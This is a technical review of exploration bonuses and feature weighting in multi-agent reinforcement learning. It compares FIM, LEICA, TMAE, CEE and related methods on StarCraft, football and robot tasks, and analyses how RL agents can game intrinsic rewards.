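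Low entropy can also mean that a feature changes often but always in the same way. Suppose one of the eight actions raised a counter by one. If the agent acted at random, the entropy of the counter's changes would be about 0.54 bits. If it learned to take that action at every step, the counter would always change by +1 and the entropy would fall to zero. The counter's weight would then rise because the agent was exploiting it. Subtracting the average over other actions doesn't prevent this, because the agent causes every change.

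The proposition is also about the entropy of the next value given the present one, while FIM's weights use the simpler entropy of the changes alone. Park and colleagues compared the two in a football scenario and found that they ranked the features almost identically, except that the two lowest-ranked features swapped places.

### Adding information about the task

Han, Dastani and Wang (2025) make nearly the opposite choice to FIM in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the revised version of their influence-scope paper. They measure how strongly each feature depends on each agent's actions and focus that agent's exploration on the features it can influence. They report better results than earlier methods in several sparse-reward tasks. Controllable features can evidently be worth exploring, but controllability is no better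 than low entropy for identifying which features are relevant.

Other researchers bring in information from the task reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, observe that an agent can strongly affect its teammates and still lower the team's return, for instance by forcing a teammate off a good route to the prey they are hunting. They multiply the influence reward by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate opens further when a step turns out better for the task than expected:

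advantage = r_ext + γ · V(next state) − V(current state)

V is the estimated future task reward. In the hunting task, removing the gate lowered the average return from 57.6 to 47.3. On three StarCraft maps, removing it lowered the average win rate from 88.8 to 84.4 percent, still above the 75.6 percent that agents reached without an influence reward. Most influence in those games was apparently useful or at least harmless. The whole team shares one gate, so it scales both agents' bonuses equally even when one helps and the other gets in the way during the same step.

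In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) present LEICA, a method that includes task information in the feature weights. Seungyul Han, a co-author of the FIM paper, also worked on LEICA, and its reward has nearly the same form as FIM's. Each feature's weight combines how strongly the feature affects the opponents' predicted response with how strongly it affects the estimated value of the state. Kim and colleagues added the value part because influence alone can favour features that affect opponents without helping the team.

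They tested the method in a StarCraft-like simulator against ten opponent configurations used in training and five new ones. The figures are win rates:

| Version | Training opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.0% | 56.5% |
| Weights from influence only | 67.6% | 40.2% |
| Weights from value only | 65.7% | 37.1% |
| No intrinsic reward | 59.4% | 28.1% |
| No comparison with other actions | 29.2% | 17.0% |

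Using both sources of weights together worked better than using either alone. The last row shows that a bonus can make agents perform worse. Without the comparison with other actions, agents with the bonus won about half as often against the training opponents as agents with no bonus.

On the map that Kim and colleagues examined, LEICA gave its highest weights early in training to the soldiers' own positions. FIM gave such features almost no weight in the Push-2-Box example. LEICA weights them highly because the soldiers' positions influence how the enemies move and attack. It also compares each action with the agent's current policy, whereas FIM compares it with random actions. The bonus can therefore encourage an agent to pace more while it is learning, but an agent that already paces at every step earns nothing for it, because pacing is what its policy would do anyway.

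LEICA's weights depend mainly on influence at first and shift towards value as the value estimates become more reliable. MAGIC's gate has no such starting phase. In Push-2-Box, every episode before the first success ends with −1, whether or not the agents moved a box, so the value estimates would provide little basis for favouring a box over an agent's own position.

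## StarCraft and football: changing only the feature weights

All eight features in Push-2-Box are positions on one grid. The states in StarCraft and football also include health, shields, directions of movement and a ball, so there are more features to weight and more ways to weight them badly. Park and colleagues compared FIM's entropy weights with three alternatives in these games, keeping the rest of the reward the same. They attribute the weaker results of some alternatives to reward hacking.

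### Four ways to weight one reward

The comparison covers four versions of the reward:

- entropy weights, which favour features whose changes are least varied
- equal weights on every feature
- weights on external features only, chosen by hand as in LAIES
- weights that favour the features with the smallest average change

The experiments use two scenarios from each game. In one StarCraft scenario, three Stalkers face five Zealots. In the other, three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. In both football scenarios, three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper, starting either near the goal or in their own half.

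The first version of the paper, which selected features instead of weighting them all, lists the ones that each rule picked.

| Scenario | Entropy | External only | Least change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | enemy health | enemy health, shields and positions | enemy health |
| Mixed teams | enemy health and shields; own health, shields and unit type | enemy health, shields and positions | enemy health and positions; own positions |
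| Football, near the goal | goalkeeper's position and direction | positions and directions of opponents and ball | own directions |
| Football, full pitch | goalkeeper's position and direction | positions and directions of opponents and ball | goalkeeper's direction; own directions |

Entropy-based selection had the highest success rates overall. Some alternatives did about as well on the Stalker map and in football near the goal, the easier scenario in each pair. On the Stalker map, the least-change rule picked the same feature as the entropy rule, so a similar result there doesn't show which rule is better.

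Park and colleagues write that when a version includes easily influenced features, such as the soldiers' own positions, agents "tend to exploit these trivial dimensions, leading to reward hacking".

### Lower success is not yet a hack

The evidence for that sentence is a set of learning curves showing the success rate during training, averaged over five runs. The paper follows trained agents step by step only for the entropy-based method. For the other versions, Park and colleagues infer the hacked behaviour from the lower success rates. They don't report how much bonus the agents earned by moving, or whether the soldiers ran about when they could have fought.

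The version with only external features provides a check on this inference. It never rewards soldiers or footballers for changing their own positions, yet it also did worse than the entropy version in the two harder scenarios. Agents exploiting their own positions can't explain that result. They may have exploited enemy positions, or the bonus may have been spread over too many features to guide them.

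Changing the weights can also change the size of the bonus. The state on the Stalker map has 68 features. If each has a weight of 1, the weights add up to 68, while the entropy weights add up to 1. The same α then makes the bonus much larger relative to the task reward. If the equal weights are instead scaled to add up to 1, the five enemy health features get only 5/68 of the total, or about 7 percent, and the reward for hurting an enemy may be too weak to learn from. A fair comparison would tune α separately for each version.

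Equal weights could also allow a hack that requires no movement. The state records each soldier's last action as a row of zeros with a single 1. With three Stalkers and 11 possible actions, these records make up 33 of the 68 features. A Stalker that switches actions changes two entries, for a total change of 2. If all 11 actions are available, ten would cause this change and one would cause none, so the average is 20/11, or about 1.82. Subtracting this average gives switching an influence of 0.18. A shot that removes a tenth of an enemy's health has an influence of 0.1 minus an average of about 0.01, or 0.09. If the equal weights cover the action records, a Stalker could earn twice as much by alternating between two useless actions as by shooting. Nobody has reported whether the agents did this.

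Another experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that any hacking was limited. They tested the eligibility trace without selecting any features. In StarCraft, this still did better than QMIX with only the task reward. A bonus that counted the soldiers' own positions was worse than a focused one but better than none. But in Push-2-Box, the trace with equal weights failed completely.

A more decisive test would start from the entropy weights and restore only the weight on the agents' own positions. If success then fell while the bonus from movement rose, that would be good evidence of hacking. Lidayan and colleagues' strict definition would also require the agents' combined return to be close to the best available.

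### Smallest change, measured in what?

The least-change rule is hard to interpret because its result depends on the features' units. In the first version of the paper, the rule used raw changes. A footballer's direction is a small number in the football state and changes by small amounts, so the rule favoured the attackers' own directions, even though these are among the easiest features for the attackers to influence.

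The revised paper defines the rule with rescaled changes, which creates a different problem. Dividing each feature's changes by their average size makes the new average 1 for almost every feature that changes at all, so a rule based on the smallest average can barely distinguish between these features.

As written, the least-change version should behave much like the version with equal weights, so its failure would add little independent evidence. If the experiments used raw changes, the comparison shows the harm of letting each feature's units determine its weight. In either case, the comparison doesn't test entropy against a sound measure of how rarely a feature changes, such as the share of steps on which it changes.

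### From football entropies to weights

For one football scenario, Park and colleagues report entropies on a scale from 0 to 1. The softmax function has a temperature of 0.1, so the ratio between two weights is

w_a / w_b = exp((H_b − H_a) / 0.1)

The attackers' positions have an entropy of 0.73 and the goalkeeper's position has 0.27. The difference is 0.46, and e^4.6 is about 100. The last column gives each weight relative to that of the goalkeeper's position:

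| Feature | Entropy | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's direction | 0.24 | 1.35 |
| Goalkeeper's position | 0.27 | 1 |
| Attackers' positions | 0.73 | 0.010 |
| Attackers' directions | 0.78 and 0.82 | 0.006 and 0.004 |
| Defender's direction | 0.96 | 0.001 |

Positions all use the same unit, so one metre of influence on the goalkeeper's position counts as much as 100 metres of influence on an attacker's own. An attacker still earns a little intrinsic reward for running about. LAIES, which splits features into internal and external, would give the defender's direction the same weight as the goalkeeper's position, while FIM gives it a thousandth of that weight.

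Park and colleagues name the goalkeeper as the main target, although the ball's direction has a lower entropy and therefore a 35 percent higher weight. The ball's direction also has three components, while the goalkeeper's position has two, so if every component has the entropy in the table, the ball's direction has about twice the total weight. However, the order of the two lowest-ranked features is not very stable, since conditioning on a feature's present value swaps them.

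A higher weight doesn't always mean more reward, because FIM multiplies the weight by the size of the influence in raw units. A kick's effect on the ball's direction may differ in size from a goalkeeper's step to the side, and the two features are measured in different units. The weights rule out the attackers' own running as a main source of bonus, but they don't show whether agents gain more from influencing the ball or the goalkeeper.

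### One Zealot after another

On the Stalker map, agents trained with the entropy-based method learned to draw the enemies into view and attack them one at a time. In the battle that Park and colleagues describe, the Stalkers focused their attacks on one Zealot from about step 20 and killed it by about step 30. The bonus for that Zealot's health then stopped, and by about step 40 they were attacking the next one.

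Concentrating fire is a good tactic because a wounded Zealot hits as hard as a healthy one. Suppose the Stalkers need a time T to kill all five. If they spread their shots evenly, all five Zealots stay alive until nearly the end, which gives the enemy 5T of attacking time. If they kill one Zealot every T/5, the total is

T/5 · (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 3T

so the Stalkers face 40 percent fewer attacks. The trace encourages this tactic because every hit on a Zealot raises the reward for the next hit on the same one.

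Enemy health is also hard to exploit on this map. A Zealot's health can fall from full to zero only once, so agents can't keep collecting the bonus as they could by flipping a light switch. Even if the bonus is larger than the reward for winning, agents have to kill every enemy to collect all of it.

That safety comes from the rules of StarCraft, not from the entropy. Shields regenerate, and the entropy rule also selected them on the mixed-team map. Earlier StarCraft agents let shields recover and then damaged them again, and nothing in the entropy weights prevents this. Health can also recover on another map Park and colleagues used, where the enemy team includes a Medivac that can heal its soldiers.

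On the mixed-team map, the selected features also included the soldiers' own health and unit type. A soldier's unit type changes only when it dies, so this change is rare. As defined, the bonus could reward soldiers for walking into enemy fire. Park and colleagues respond that agents influence enemy health more directly, so the trace builds up there. The comparison with other actions should also help, because an attack already under way usually lands whatever the soldier does in the next step.

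The entropy rule produced a useful bonus for damaging enemies without any built-in information that enemy health mattered. The bonus resembles the frequent rewards that StarCraft's designers had written by hand, which are given for damage and kills as well as wins. On the Stalker map, QMIX with those handwritten rewards reached a 60 percent success rate after 4.21 million steps, compared with 5.73 million for FIM with sparse reward. On the mixed-team map, FIM was faster, taking 8.26 million steps compared with 13.05 million for QMIX.

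### Drawing the goalkeeper out of position

In football, the goalkeeper usually stands still and moves only when an attacker brings the ball near the goal, so the goalkeeper's position has low entropy. Park and colleagues describe an attack across the full pitch in which the agents began to earn a bonus at about step 70 by slightly influencing the goalkeeper from a distance, and continued to do so as they approached. Near step 130, the goalkeeper briefly moved out of position and an attacker scored.

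Moving the goalkeeper is a good proxy for scoring when an attacker has the ball within shooting range and the movement opens up part of the goal. But goalkeepers often move for good reason, such as coming out towards an attacker, which may leave less of the goal to aim at. The agent still gets the same bonus, because the bonus depends on the size of the change, not its direction. Opening a gap also doesn't help if no attacker can shoot before it closes.

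*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of agents that satisfied the wording of an objective but not its purpose, includes a case from the same football simulator. A player who was supposed to beat the goalkeeper one-on-one instead kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper had to take the throw-in, which left the player with a clear shot. Both the proxy and the task would have favored this unwanted trick, since a bonus for displacing the goalkeeper could only have encouraged it and the resulting goal would have counted as a success.

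The agents could instead make the goalkeeper shuffle from side to side and never shoot. Whether that pays depends on α. Suppose the following, using settings from the first version of the paper where it gives them:

- The attackers have an influence of 0.01 per step on one coordinate of the goalkeeper's position, or about half a metre.
- The two coordinates of the goalkeeper's position and the two of its direction share the weight equally, so each has 0.25.
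- The trace multiplier is at its maximum of 10.

At α = 10, the bonus is 10 · 0.25 · 10 · 0.01 = 0.25 per step. A goal is worth 100, and with a discount factor of 0.99, delaying it by one step reduces its value by 1. Agents that can score therefore do better to shoot at once unless the bonus exceeds 1 per step, which happens when α is above 40. Agents that have not yet learned to score have no goal reward to lose by waiting, so they might still settle on shuffling the goalkeeper at a lower α.

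A footballer could also exploit the weight on the ball's direction by knocking the ball back and forth, which would keep changing its direction without bringing it closer to the goal. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a similar case, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the best target changes during an attack. Far from the goal, the attackers need to advance the ball, and the goalkeeper matters only once they are close. The revised method updates its weights over the course of training, but this doesn't adapt them to each stage of an attack. The gate that Yu and colleagues use could help, because it reduces the influence reward when a step doesn't improve the team's prospects. It would need a value estimate good enough to distinguish defensive movements that open a useful gap from those that don't.

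### Too much bonus, even with good weights

In the first version of the paper, Park and colleagues tested six values of α from 0.1 to 50 in the same four scenarios. The bonus had little effect on learning when α was too small. When α was too large, the agents pursued the bonus, neglected the task reward and settled on worse behaviour. The revised paper examines a narrower range, from 5 to 20.

The wider test is stronger evidence of a conflict between bonus and task than the comparison of weights, because it changes only the scale. It also shows that the entropy weights don't remove the conflict. They allow a bonus large enough to guide exploration, but the designer still has to find the right scale. In the first version, the chosen α was 10 for football near the goal and 1 for the same players on the full pitch.

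The update rate φ requires a similar compromise between weights that adapt too slowly and a target that changes too often. Some instability seems likely because enemy health changes more often and by more varied amounts as the Stalkers learn to attack. This can raise its entropy and lower its weight, which weakens the incentive to influence the right feature. Slow updates give the team time to start winning before that happens.

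Park and colleagues also added the entropy weights to LAIES, and its performance improved. LAIES measures influence differently from FIM and has no trace, so this result helps separate the effect of the weights from that of the rest of FIM. The LAIES bonus already excluded the agents' own positions, so the gain came from choosing among external features. The gain of about 12 percent in Overcooked was measured for FIM as a whole, so the trace may account for part of it.

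## Choosing features by their causal effect on the task reward

Entropy weights favour features whose changes vary little, whether the feature is a heavy, irrelevant crate or a door that the task requires. Park and colleagues compute these weights without using the task reward. TMAE and CEE, two methods from the AAAI conference of January 2026, search the agents' past experience for features that affect the task reward and concentrate learning on those. This causal selection can distinguish the door from the crate, but only after the agents have opened the door at least once.

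### Selection without any reward

*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) notes that a task's reward usually depends on only a few features. When two agents push a heavy box around a 15 × 15 grid, the state has 15⁶ (about 11 million) possible values, but the reward depends only on the box's position, which has 225.

Their method, CMAE, counts visits in restricted spaces, each of which keeps some features of the state and ignores the rest. It starts with single features and gradually adds combinations. For each space it computes a normalised entropy:

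η = −Σ p(s) · log p(s) / log(number of possible values)

p(s) is the share of visits in which the chosen features had the values s. η is 1 if the agents have visited all values equally often and close to 0 if they have nearly always seen the same value. CMAE favors spaces with a low η. Within the chosen space, it picks a rarely seen state from past experience and trains the agents to return to it. Park and colleagues' entropy measures how varied a feature's changes are, whereas CMAE's measures how evenly the agents have covered its values, but both would direct agents to the crate.

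CMAE also trains two sets of policies. The exploration policies earn a bonus for reaching the chosen state. The target policies learn from the same experience but receive only the task reward, and they gradually take over choosing all the actions. The bonus can't outweigh the task reward in the final policies because their reward never includes it.

On a small StarCraft map with sparse reward, CMAE won 47.7 percent of battles, though its five runs varied widely. The win rate fell to 25.4 percent when a single set of policies both explored and performed the task, and to 9.4 percent when the agents explored the full state space instead of restricted spaces. CMAE solved the box task in every run but never won with three Stalkers against five Zealots.

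Xu, Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea to weight an exploration bonus in *Subspace-Aware Exploration for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Tasks*. They assume that the features whose values the agents have covered least evenly are the most likely to matter. In a battle of five marines against six, their bonus concentrated on the health of both sides and on the marines' weapon cooldown, the wait between shots. These are sensible features to focus on for winning a fight, even though the method used no information about the reward to set the weights.

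### Successful episodes that teach nothing

In *TMAE*, Sun, Yao and colleagues trained agents with seven existing methods on a box-pushing task for 60,000 steps, counted the training episodes in which the agents reached the goal, and then tested the trained agents.

| Method | Training episodes that reached the goal | Tests won |
|---|---|---|
| ICES | 233 | 3.2% |
| Random network distillation | 201 | 4.8% |
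| EMC | 153 | 5.2% |
| SMMAE | 72 | 0% |
| CDS | 12 | 0% |
| COIN | 0 | 0% |
| QMIX | 0 | 0% |

ICES, which rewards agents for their individual contributions to exploration, found the goal most often but failed almost every test. Sun and colleagues conclude that such methods can find successes without learning from them.

There are other possible explanations. Training was short compared with CMAE's runs on its own box task, which lasted 3 million steps. The bonus may also have outweighed the task reward, so that agents reached the goal while seeking the bonus and then kept seeking it. The results in the table can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't include TMAE.

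TMAE (Targeted Multi-Agent Exploration) alternates between two phases. The agents first explore with an intrinsic reward. The system then analyses the stored experience to find which parts of the state affect the task reward, and uses the result to weight the intrinsic reward for the next K steps.

### The average causal effect

TMAE divides the state into subspaces. In StarCraft, a subspace can be as small as one enemy's health. For each subspace, the system estimates how the probabilities of the possible rewards would change if someone set that subspace to a given value from outside. The average causal effect of subspace i is

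ACE_i = (1/N_i) · Σ_s KL( P(r | do(S_i = s)) ‖ P(r) )

The sum runs over the N_i values that the subspace can take, "do" marks the outside intervention, and KL is the same divergence as in the social-influence reward. LAIES uses the same kind of intervention to measure how actions affect the state, whereas TMAE measures how the state affects the reward.

Suppose a door is open in 10 percent of the stored steps, and the team receives a reward of 1 in exactly those steps. Setting the door to open raises the probability of a reward from 0.1 to 1, which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Setting it to closed lowers the probability to 0, which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. The door's effect is the average of the two, about 1.20. Switching a light or moving the crate leaves the probability at 0.1, so both have an effect of zero.

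### Removing the agents' habits

Comparing rewarded steps with unrewarded ones would not be enough to identify a feature's causal effect, because the agents' behavior can make a feature correlate with the reward. Suppose pressing a button always earns a reward of 1, and the agents press it on 90 percent of steps when a light is on but only 10 percent when it is off. The light then appears to raise the chance of a reward from 0.1 to 0.9, although it has no effect. The agents' earlier states and actions can create the same kind of false link, because they influence both the present state and the next action.

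TMAE removes the link by replacing the agents' actions with actions drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the state or the history. If the agents then press the button half the time, the chance of a reward is 0.5 whether the light is on or off, so the light's effect is zero.

The system can't replay the past with other actions, so it trains a reward model, which predicts the reward from a state and an action. It takes stored states, overwrites the subspace in question with the value s, and averages the model's predictions over these altered states and the replacement actions:

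P(r | do(S_i = s)) = Σ_a P\*(a) · Σ_state P(r | a, altered state) · P(state)

P\*(a) is the fixed distribution of actions. The formula requires predictions for combinations of states and actions that the agents may never have tried. If they had never pressed the button in the dark, the model would have to extrapolate the result from other cases. Overwriting one feature can also create impossible states, such as an open door when nobody has stood on the plate that opens it.

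The effects then serve as weights in the intrinsic reward:

r_int = Σ_i ACE_i · f(s_i)

where f is a visit-count bonus that is larger for values the agents have seldom seen. TMAE therefore pays for rare values of relevant features. Changing a feature back and forth between two familiar values earns little, because the bonus for both has already faded.

The fading matters as much as the causal weights, because the weights can exclude the light and the crate but don't stop an agent from repeatedly changing a feature that affects the task reward, such as StarCraft shields or its own position in the room with the plate.

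### TMAE in StarCraft and football

Sun and colleagues tested TMAE against five other exploration methods in five StarCraft and three football scenarios, with five runs each. TMAE learned faster than all of them in the six hardest scenarios and about as well as the best in the other two. They report these results as learning curves, without final win rates. They did not compare TMAE with CMAE or Xu and colleagues' method, the two methods most similar to TMAE without its causal step.

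They also removed parts of the method in one football and one StarCraft scenario. With equal weights on all subspaces, the visit-count bonus performed moderately better than QMIX. The causal weights added much more. When they stopped replacing actions, the method kept most of its advantage, but its football results varied more between runs. The agents' habits evidently did not distort the weights enough to make them useless.

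Sun and colleagues also show the weights after 2 million steps in the battle of five marines against six. The averages below group them by type of feature:

| Feature | Average weight | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy health | 0.73 | 0.66–0.80 |
| Own weapon cooldown | 0.62 | 0.48–0.73 |
| Own health | 0.45 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Horizontal position, both sides | 0.26 | 0.13–0.42 |
| Vertical position, both sides | 0.12 | 0.07–0.23 |

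The order fits the task reward, which was 10 for killing an enemy and −5 for losing a marine. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that TMAE discovered the structure of the reward. But Xu and colleagues found a preference for health and weapon cooldown on the same map without using the reward, so results from this map can't show that the causal analysis was necessary. A map with an irrelevant feature that rarely changes would be a better test.

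The marines' own positions still account for about 14 percent of the total weight, so TMAE's bonus for moving to new places is far from negligible, though it fades as the places become familiar. Sun and colleagues didn't report how much of the bonus the agents earned from each feature.

### A mask on the mixing network

In *Causality-Aware Efficient Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues select features for a different purpose. Their method, CEE, builds on QMIX, whose mixing network normally receives the full state. CEE hides from it the features that seem to affect the reward least.

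It finds them by applying DirectLiNGAM to stored states and rewards. This algorithm, published by Shimizu and colleagues in 2011, assumes that every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. It first looks for a variable that no other variable causes, subtracts that variable's influence from the rest, and repeats until all the variables are in causal order. It then estimates the strength of each link. When the reward comes last in the order, the strengths of the links from the state features to the reward are essentially the coefficients of a linear regression of the reward on those features.

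CEE sets the k features with the weakest links to zero and leaves the others unchanged:

masked state = state × mask, where the mask is 0 for the k weakest features and 1 for the rest

Q_tot = Mixer(Q_1, …, Q_n, masked state)

The mask is meant to make the team's value easier to learn. It isn't part of an intrinsic reward for change, so an agent earns nothing extra by changing a feature that the mask keeps. The agent can also still change the hidden features. The mask therefore doesn't cause or fix the hack in which agents collect a bonus by moving about.

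Units could still affect which features are chosen. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres makes its regression coefficient a hundred times smaller, which could put that feature in the bottom k. Cao and colleagues don't describe any rescaling of the features before this step.

The second part of CEE does add a bonus. It applies DirectLiNGAM to the agents' actions and the reward, which gives each agent i a weight M_i. The bonus is a weighted entropy of the agents' choices:

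H_c = −Σ_i M_i · Σ_a π_i(a) · log π_i(a)

where π_i(a) is the probability that agent i takes action a. The bonus rewards agents for keeping their choices varied, and it rewards the agents with more effect on the task more strongly. An agent could collect it by acting at random. The scale that worked best, 0.0001, leaves little to gain that way. Five agents with weights of 1, each choosing among ten equally likely actions, would earn 0.0001 · 5 · ln 10, or about 0.001 per step.

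### CEE's results

Cao and colleagues report win rates on SMACv2, the randomised version of the StarCraft tasks. Soft-QMIX, which adds an entropy bonus without causal weights, is the most informative comparison. Each figure below is an average over the game's three races:

| Setting | QMIX | Soft-QMIX | CEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five against five | 65.7% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Ten against ten | 61.0% | 71.2% | 78.5% |
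| Five against five, 90-degree field of view | 30.9% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Five against five, 30-degree field of view | 4.8% | 8.9% | 12.3% |

CEE had the highest win rate in all 12 scenarios behind these averages, but some of its leads are small. In one scenario, its win rate was 80.1 percent and the next best method's was 79.4 percent, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

In the harder of two football scenarios, CEE won 63.6 percent, compared with 50.0 for LAIES, 47.2 for VDN and 41.5 for QMIX. VDN is an older method that adds the agents' values together without using the state. It beat QMIX in both scenarios, which fits Cao and colleagues' view that irrelevant features can harm a mixing network. But in the easier scenario, CEE won 70.6 percent and VDN 70.1, so ignoring the state altogether worked nearly as well as masking it.

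The ablation, on three five-against-five scenarios, is hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues conclude that the agent weights matter more than the mask and that either part alone beats QMIX. But they also describe the version without the mask as worse than both QMIX and the version without agent weights, which would contradict both conclusions. The agent weights they plot for one scenario range only from about 1.00 to 1.10, so the most influential agent received at most about 10 percent more bonus than the least influential. If removing the agent weights also removed the entropy bonus, the loss of the bonus may account for most of the difference.

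### Before the first reward

The main objection to causal selection is that nobody can estimate a feature's effect on a reward the agent has never received. If every stored reward is zero, the probability of a zero reward is 1 whatever the features are. Each divergence in TMAE's formula is then ln(1/1) = 0, so all the weights are zero, and so is the weighted bonus. A regression gives every feature a coefficient of zero, so CEE has no basis for choosing which k features to hide and might hide the one that matters most.

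Penalties help only a little. A StarCraft team that has lost every battle can learn which features are associated with defeat, but it has no victories from which to learn which features lead to winning.

TMAE falls back on its first step, ordinary exploration with an intrinsic reward. Sun and colleagues don't say which weights apply before the first reward arrives. In the box-pushing table, five of the seven methods reached the goal without causal weights, which partly answers the objection. The problem hardly arose in StarCraft, because the team received a reward or a penalty whenever a soldier died on either side. Han and colleagues call this setting sparse, and use "super-sparse" for settings where only the battle's result counts. TMAE's football tests were stricter, because the reward depended only on winning or losing.

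Cao and colleagues describe no fallback for the period before the causal estimates become meaningful. Until then, CEE amounts to QMIX with an entropy bonus and an arbitrary mask. They don't state how often their StarCraft agents received a reward, but plain QMIX won 63 to 69 percent of the five-against-five battles, which suggests that rewards were frequent. If so, their results provide little evidence about how CEE performs on tasks where agents have yet to receive a first reward.

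Han and colleagues' influence-scope method, ISA, gets around part of the problem by learning about influence first and relevance later. In 2,000 to 10,000 steps, mostly of random actions, it measures how much knowing an agent's action reduces the uncertainty about each feature's change:

I(Δs_k ; a_i | the other agents' actions)

If this value exceeds a threshold of 0.3, feature k belongs to the scope of that action. An agent's scope combines the scopes of all its actions. Determining these scopes requires no reward. Until the first success, each agent receives a visit-count bonus only for features within its scope.

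After a success, the system stores the final state and builds a goal for each agent from only the features that the agent can influence. A marine's goal includes its own position and the enemies' health. As with Qu and colleagues' key states, the agent earns an intrinsic reward for getting closer to these values, and pacing back and forth earns nothing overall. A single stored success was enough to start this phase in all the experiments.

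Unlike TMAE, ISA was tested on StarCraft maps with the super-sparse reward. On a map where two Stalkers attack a stationary defensive structure, it did 56 percent better than the best competing method after 1.6 million steps. It failed to learn when the influence scopes were removed.

It is impossible to tell from one successful state which of its features caused the success, so the place where a marine happened to stand when the last enemy died becomes part of the marine's goal. Han and colleagues reduce this problem with a weighting factor of 0 or 0.2, which gives features outside the whole team's common influence, such as a marine's own position, less weight than shared ones such as enemy health. They chose the factor separately for different tasks, so the protection against easily influenced features still depends partly on a person's choice.

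### Four successes or forty

A first success makes causal selection possible but not reliable. Suppose the state has 40 irrelevant on-off features, each equally likely to be on or off. The chance that a given feature has the same value in four successful episodes is 2 · (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 8, so about five of the 40 will look perfectly linked to success. With 40 successes, this coincidence is practically impossible.

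Nguyen, Le and Venkatesh (2024), in *Variable-Agnostic Causal Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, observed this difficulty with a single agent. Their method, VACERL, requires the agent to reach the goal by accident a few times before causal analysis begins. In a grid world with two rooms, where the agent had to move a ball away from a door, fetch a key, open the door and pick up a box, it spent the first 300,000 of 2 million training steps exploring at random.

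A neural network then learns to predict the last step of each successful episode from the earlier steps. The steps it relies on most become candidates for a causal graph, and the agent receives an intrinsic reward for repeating the steps that the graph connects to the goal. With four successful episodes, the network attended to every action in one corner of the map, but with 40 it singled out picking up the key and opening the door.

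Nguyen and colleagues also divide the reward by the square root of the number of visits, partly because the early graph is unreliable. Without this division, the agent still learned but performed worse. In the two-room task, an ordinary visit-count bonus (average return 0.94) did about as well as VACERL (0.90). When the researchers added an action that showed the agent random noise, the ordinary bonus failed and VACERL kept working. Watching the noise does not lead to the box, so a good causal graph leaves it out.

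With three rooms, only VACERL made progress in 50 million steps. Its average return over three runs was 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.50, consistent with one successful run and two complete failures.

Relying heavily on early causal estimates can also keep an agent from improving them. In a simulated reaching task with a robot arm, Nguyen and colleagues replaced some of the random intermediate goals with goals from the causal graph. Replacing 50 or 70 percent sped up learning, but replacing 90 percent made it worse. They attribute the decline to too little exploration, which left the causal analysis with too few successful episodes.

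### Effects that a linear model misses

Even with plentiful rewards, a method can miss a feature's effect if its model can't represent that effect. Suppose a corridor has five positions, numbered −2 to 2, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at position 0 and no reward elsewhere. Moving right into the centre raises the reward, and moving right out of it lowers the reward. If the agent visits all five positions equally often, the best straight line through the data is flat. A method like DirectLiNGAM would then estimate that position has no effect, and CEE might hide the only feature that matters.

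TMAE's formula handles this case. The overall chance of a reward is 0.2. Setting the position to 0 gives a divergence of ln 5, or about 1.61, and setting it to any other value gives ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The average causal effect is 0.50.

CEE gives each agent a single weight, which suggests that each action enters the model as one number. But StarCraft's action numbers are only labels, so renumbering the actions could change the weights. DirectLiNGAM also needs non-Gaussian noise to determine the direction of a causal link, while Cao and colleagues' equation for the reward assumes Gaussian noise. The direction is already known here, because the present reward can't cause the present state, so this mismatch may do little harm.

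TMAE can also miss features that matter, because it evaluates one subspace at a time. Suppose two agents receive a reward whenever they are in the same one of two rooms, and each is equally likely to be in either. Setting either agent's room leaves the chance of a reward at one half, so both features get a weight of zero, although together they determine the reward. Treating the two positions as one subspace would solve this, but the 38 features in Sun and colleagues' marine battle already form 703 pairs. CMAE searches combinations of up to three features, but it doesn't use the task reward to guide the search.

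## Robot arms: moving the object instead of the arm

Nearly every command to a robot arm moves the arm, but an object on the table moves only if the arm reaches it. A reward for change in every feature therefore mostly rewards moving the arm. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) found that an arm taking random actions in a simulated pick-and-place task could affect the object on only 3.3 percent of time steps. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* that walking robots have an easier task, because at every time step their commands act on the position they are supposed to change.

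### Skills that never touch the object

The failure is easy to see in unsupervised skill discovery, where a robot practises without a task reward to learn skills for later tasks. At the start of each episode, the system draws a skill z, a label or short list of numbers, and gives it to the policy as an extra input. An intrinsic reward encourages different behaviour for different skills. A second policy can then tackle a task by choosing skills one after another.

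In DIAYN, a widely used method of this kind, a network q tries to guess the skill from the state:

r_int = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing z. With 16 equally likely skills, the reward can't exceed ln 16, or about 2.77, which the robot earns when the network is certain of the skill. An arm that holds 16 recognisably different poses already gets there, so moving the object as well would add nothing.

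LSD, a later method, rewards distance:

r_int = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

Here s′ is the next state and φ maps states to points in the space of skills. The constraint prevents φ from inflating distances, so the robot has to travel far in the direction z specifies. Without discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z. Pacing back and forth therefore earns nothing, whereas it would earn reward under a plain change-based scheme. But a centimetre of gripper movement still counts as much as a centimetre of object movement, and the gripper is far easier to move.

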